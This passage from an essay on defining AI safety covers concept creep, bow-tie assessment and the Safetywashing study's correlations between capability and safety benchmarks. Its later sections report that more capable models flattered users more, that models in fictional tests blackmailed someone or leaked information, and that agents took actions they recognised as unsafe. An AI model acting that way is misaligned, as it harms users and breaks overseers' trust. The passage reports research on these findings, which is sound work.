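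Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion just after people had read a few alarming headlines. One batch of such headlines probably doesn't make people care much less about bias or misinformation. But critics also worry about the effects of years of coverage and about how officials and funders spend money. The experiments provide less evidence about spending, which is the concern that matters for a definition. A person can rate every risk as high, but a minister who hires ten scientists to study biological weapons can't also have them study risk scores used in courts.

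### How far should "harm" stretch?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) gave an early and prominent argument for a broader field. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their trust and safety teams, which dealt with harm from existing products. They thought that the technical agenda was inadequate and that companies and governments would use unchecked technology to gain power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy.

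*AI safety on whose terms?* proposes a *sociotechnical* alternative, which studies software together with the people and institutions that use it. The paper claims that only such an approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. It is hard to prove that no other approach would work, but this one suits harm from systems that work as designed particularly well, since that harm often depends on how people use them. That November, Lazar helped run a meeting between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes.

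#### A concept that has crept

Two 2025 papers from the University of York consider how such broadening affects the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli borrow the idea of *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word spread *horizontally* to new kinds of case, such as bullying among adults at work, and *vertically* to milder ones, such as acts that were not repeated or intended.

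Safety engineering is usually concerned with harm to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has spread beyond this to injustice and existential risk, which are different kinds of harm, and to milder harms, such as slight effects on mood and wellbeing. By this measure, existential risk is a newer topic, although people who want to restrict AI safety to it often describe the other topics as the new ones. Counting existential risk as a different kind of harm is debatable, since extinction is about as serious as harm to health can get. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human control and of people's ability to shape their own lives.

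Haslam's two directions of concept creep don't include the cause of harm. But the concept of bullying widened partly because people stopped requiring the harm to be deliberate. The wide definition of AI safety makes almost the reverse change by no longer requiring the harm to be accidental. Whether this counts as creep depends on the starting point. Compared with the general definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, nothing has changed. But Fearnley and Habli also start from ISO 26262, the car standard for malfunctions, and compared with that, the range of causes has widened as well.

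One benefit of a wide definition is that people who assess risks look at more of them and see how they interact. Another is that when "safety" could mean many things, the writer of a *safety case* has to state which harms it covers and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear engineers developed the idea more than sixty years ago. The drawbacks of a wide definition include quarrels between researchers and an overloaded field. If everything becomes a safety issue, the word "safety" also becomes too vague to be useful.

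#### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

The other York paper, *Risk of What?*, excludes systemic harm, which Fearnley and colleagues think existing risk assessment can't handle. It includes psychological harm, citing social media as a precedent. Governments changed their rules after evidence grew that the platforms could affect mental health, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

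An assessment might use a *bow-tie diagram*, a standard engineering tool. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. Possible causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, along with measures that could prevent the event, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. The consequences go on the right, along with measures that could limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot.

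This method works well for an abusive message because there is an event to put in the middle. It works less well for another of their examples, Dora, the telephone assistant that might wear out doctors by taking all the easy patients. Dora's calls go as planned and the exhaustion builds up over months, so there is no obvious event to prevent. They find much the same difficulty with systemic harm. But some systemic harm is easy to measure. ProPublica's reporters calculated the racial gap in COMPAS's errors from public records, while nobody has yet measured whether Dora exhausts anyone. The method's limits therefore depend more on whether harm comes from separate events or builds up slowly than on whether it is psychological or systemic. Harm from working systems often builds up slowly.

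Methods for assessing harm can also improve. Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to work with mental health professionals, and they mention that a similar strategy succeeded when engineers began to include environmental damage and got help assessing it. The same could plausibly happen for at least the measurable kinds of systemic harm.

One of the more durable arguments for a narrow definition treats "safe AI" as one part of "ethical AI", which also deals with social, political and economic harm. Separating safety from these other concerns makes it easier to see when making a system safer makes it less fair, or when making it fairer makes it less safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead want the same teams to work on both. Either arrangement could work, provided that someone is responsible for the harms that the definition of "safety" excludes.

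### Safetywashing, and who can claim its lesson

A company that trains a larger model can often report better scores on safety tests without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, and measures how easily this could happen with the models of the time.

They first gave each model a capability score based on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the results on a common scale and combined them in a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. That single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. When no models tie, the formula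 for this *Spearman correlation* is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the five most capable models, in order of capability, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety test. Four of them are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean that the safety ranking was the exact reverse of the capability ranking.

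| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting written tricks that bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not stereotyping when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
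| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked how capable the models were. More capable models made fewer factual mistakes, but they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Those last two results matter more for harm from systems that work as designed, because training can reward flattery and a model that knows more biology is better by most specifications. A field that studied only errors might therefore spend much of its time on problems that bigger models would have reduced anyway.

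The pattern has exceptions. A trick that bypasses a safeguard looks like a failure, yet more capable models were no better at resisting such tricks. The test's design also almost guarantees the weapons result, because it measures dangerous knowledge and gives models a worse score for having it.

#### What later studies add

These figures describe chat models from 2024 and earlier, and newer work suggests caution about any single correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Among the first seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless behaviour in one test tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks in another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, so the apparent trade-off was an accident of the small sample.

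They also found that a model with no judgement can outscore models that have some. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, so it scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

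The link with capability also depended on the measure. More knowledgeable models did better on R-Judge when the score rewarded catching unsafe records, but they were hardly any better at recognising safe ones. When Wang and colleagues gave models fictional chances to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs of the same pattern across several tests. It also reports that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which helps explain why a high score for moral knowledge is poor evidence of safe behaviour.

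#### An argument for narrowing, or for widening?

Both sides warn of safetywashing, but they use the word differently. Fearnley and Habli cite the 2024 study when they caution that mixing safety with other good qualities makes it harder to measure and easier to fake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that if safety meant only distant catastrophes, companies could talk about it constantly while resisting effective rules.

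Ren and colleagues wanted a narrower definition, limited to research goals that are measurably separate from general capability. But their results don't favour the usual proposals for narrowing the field. Most of the bias tests they examined met this standard, because a company couldn't improve its score much just by building a more capable model. Most tests of alignment with human preferences and of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors, did not meet it, although people who worry about catastrophe favour both subjects. Companies could still misuse a bias test. Google DeepMind presented its results on one version of BBQ as progress on safety. In that version the question supplies the answer, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension.

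Ren and colleagues' definition also has an odd consequence for the bedside camera. An engineer who taught it to recognise patients who get up slowly would prevent broken hips, but the work wouldn't count as safety research if more capable models did this better anyway. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would clearly count it. But they also want to rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and a project that only brings forward an improvement already on its way prevents less, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ren and colleagues have a good reason to give such a project low priority, but the patients who would fall before the improvement arrived are a reason to still count it as safety research.
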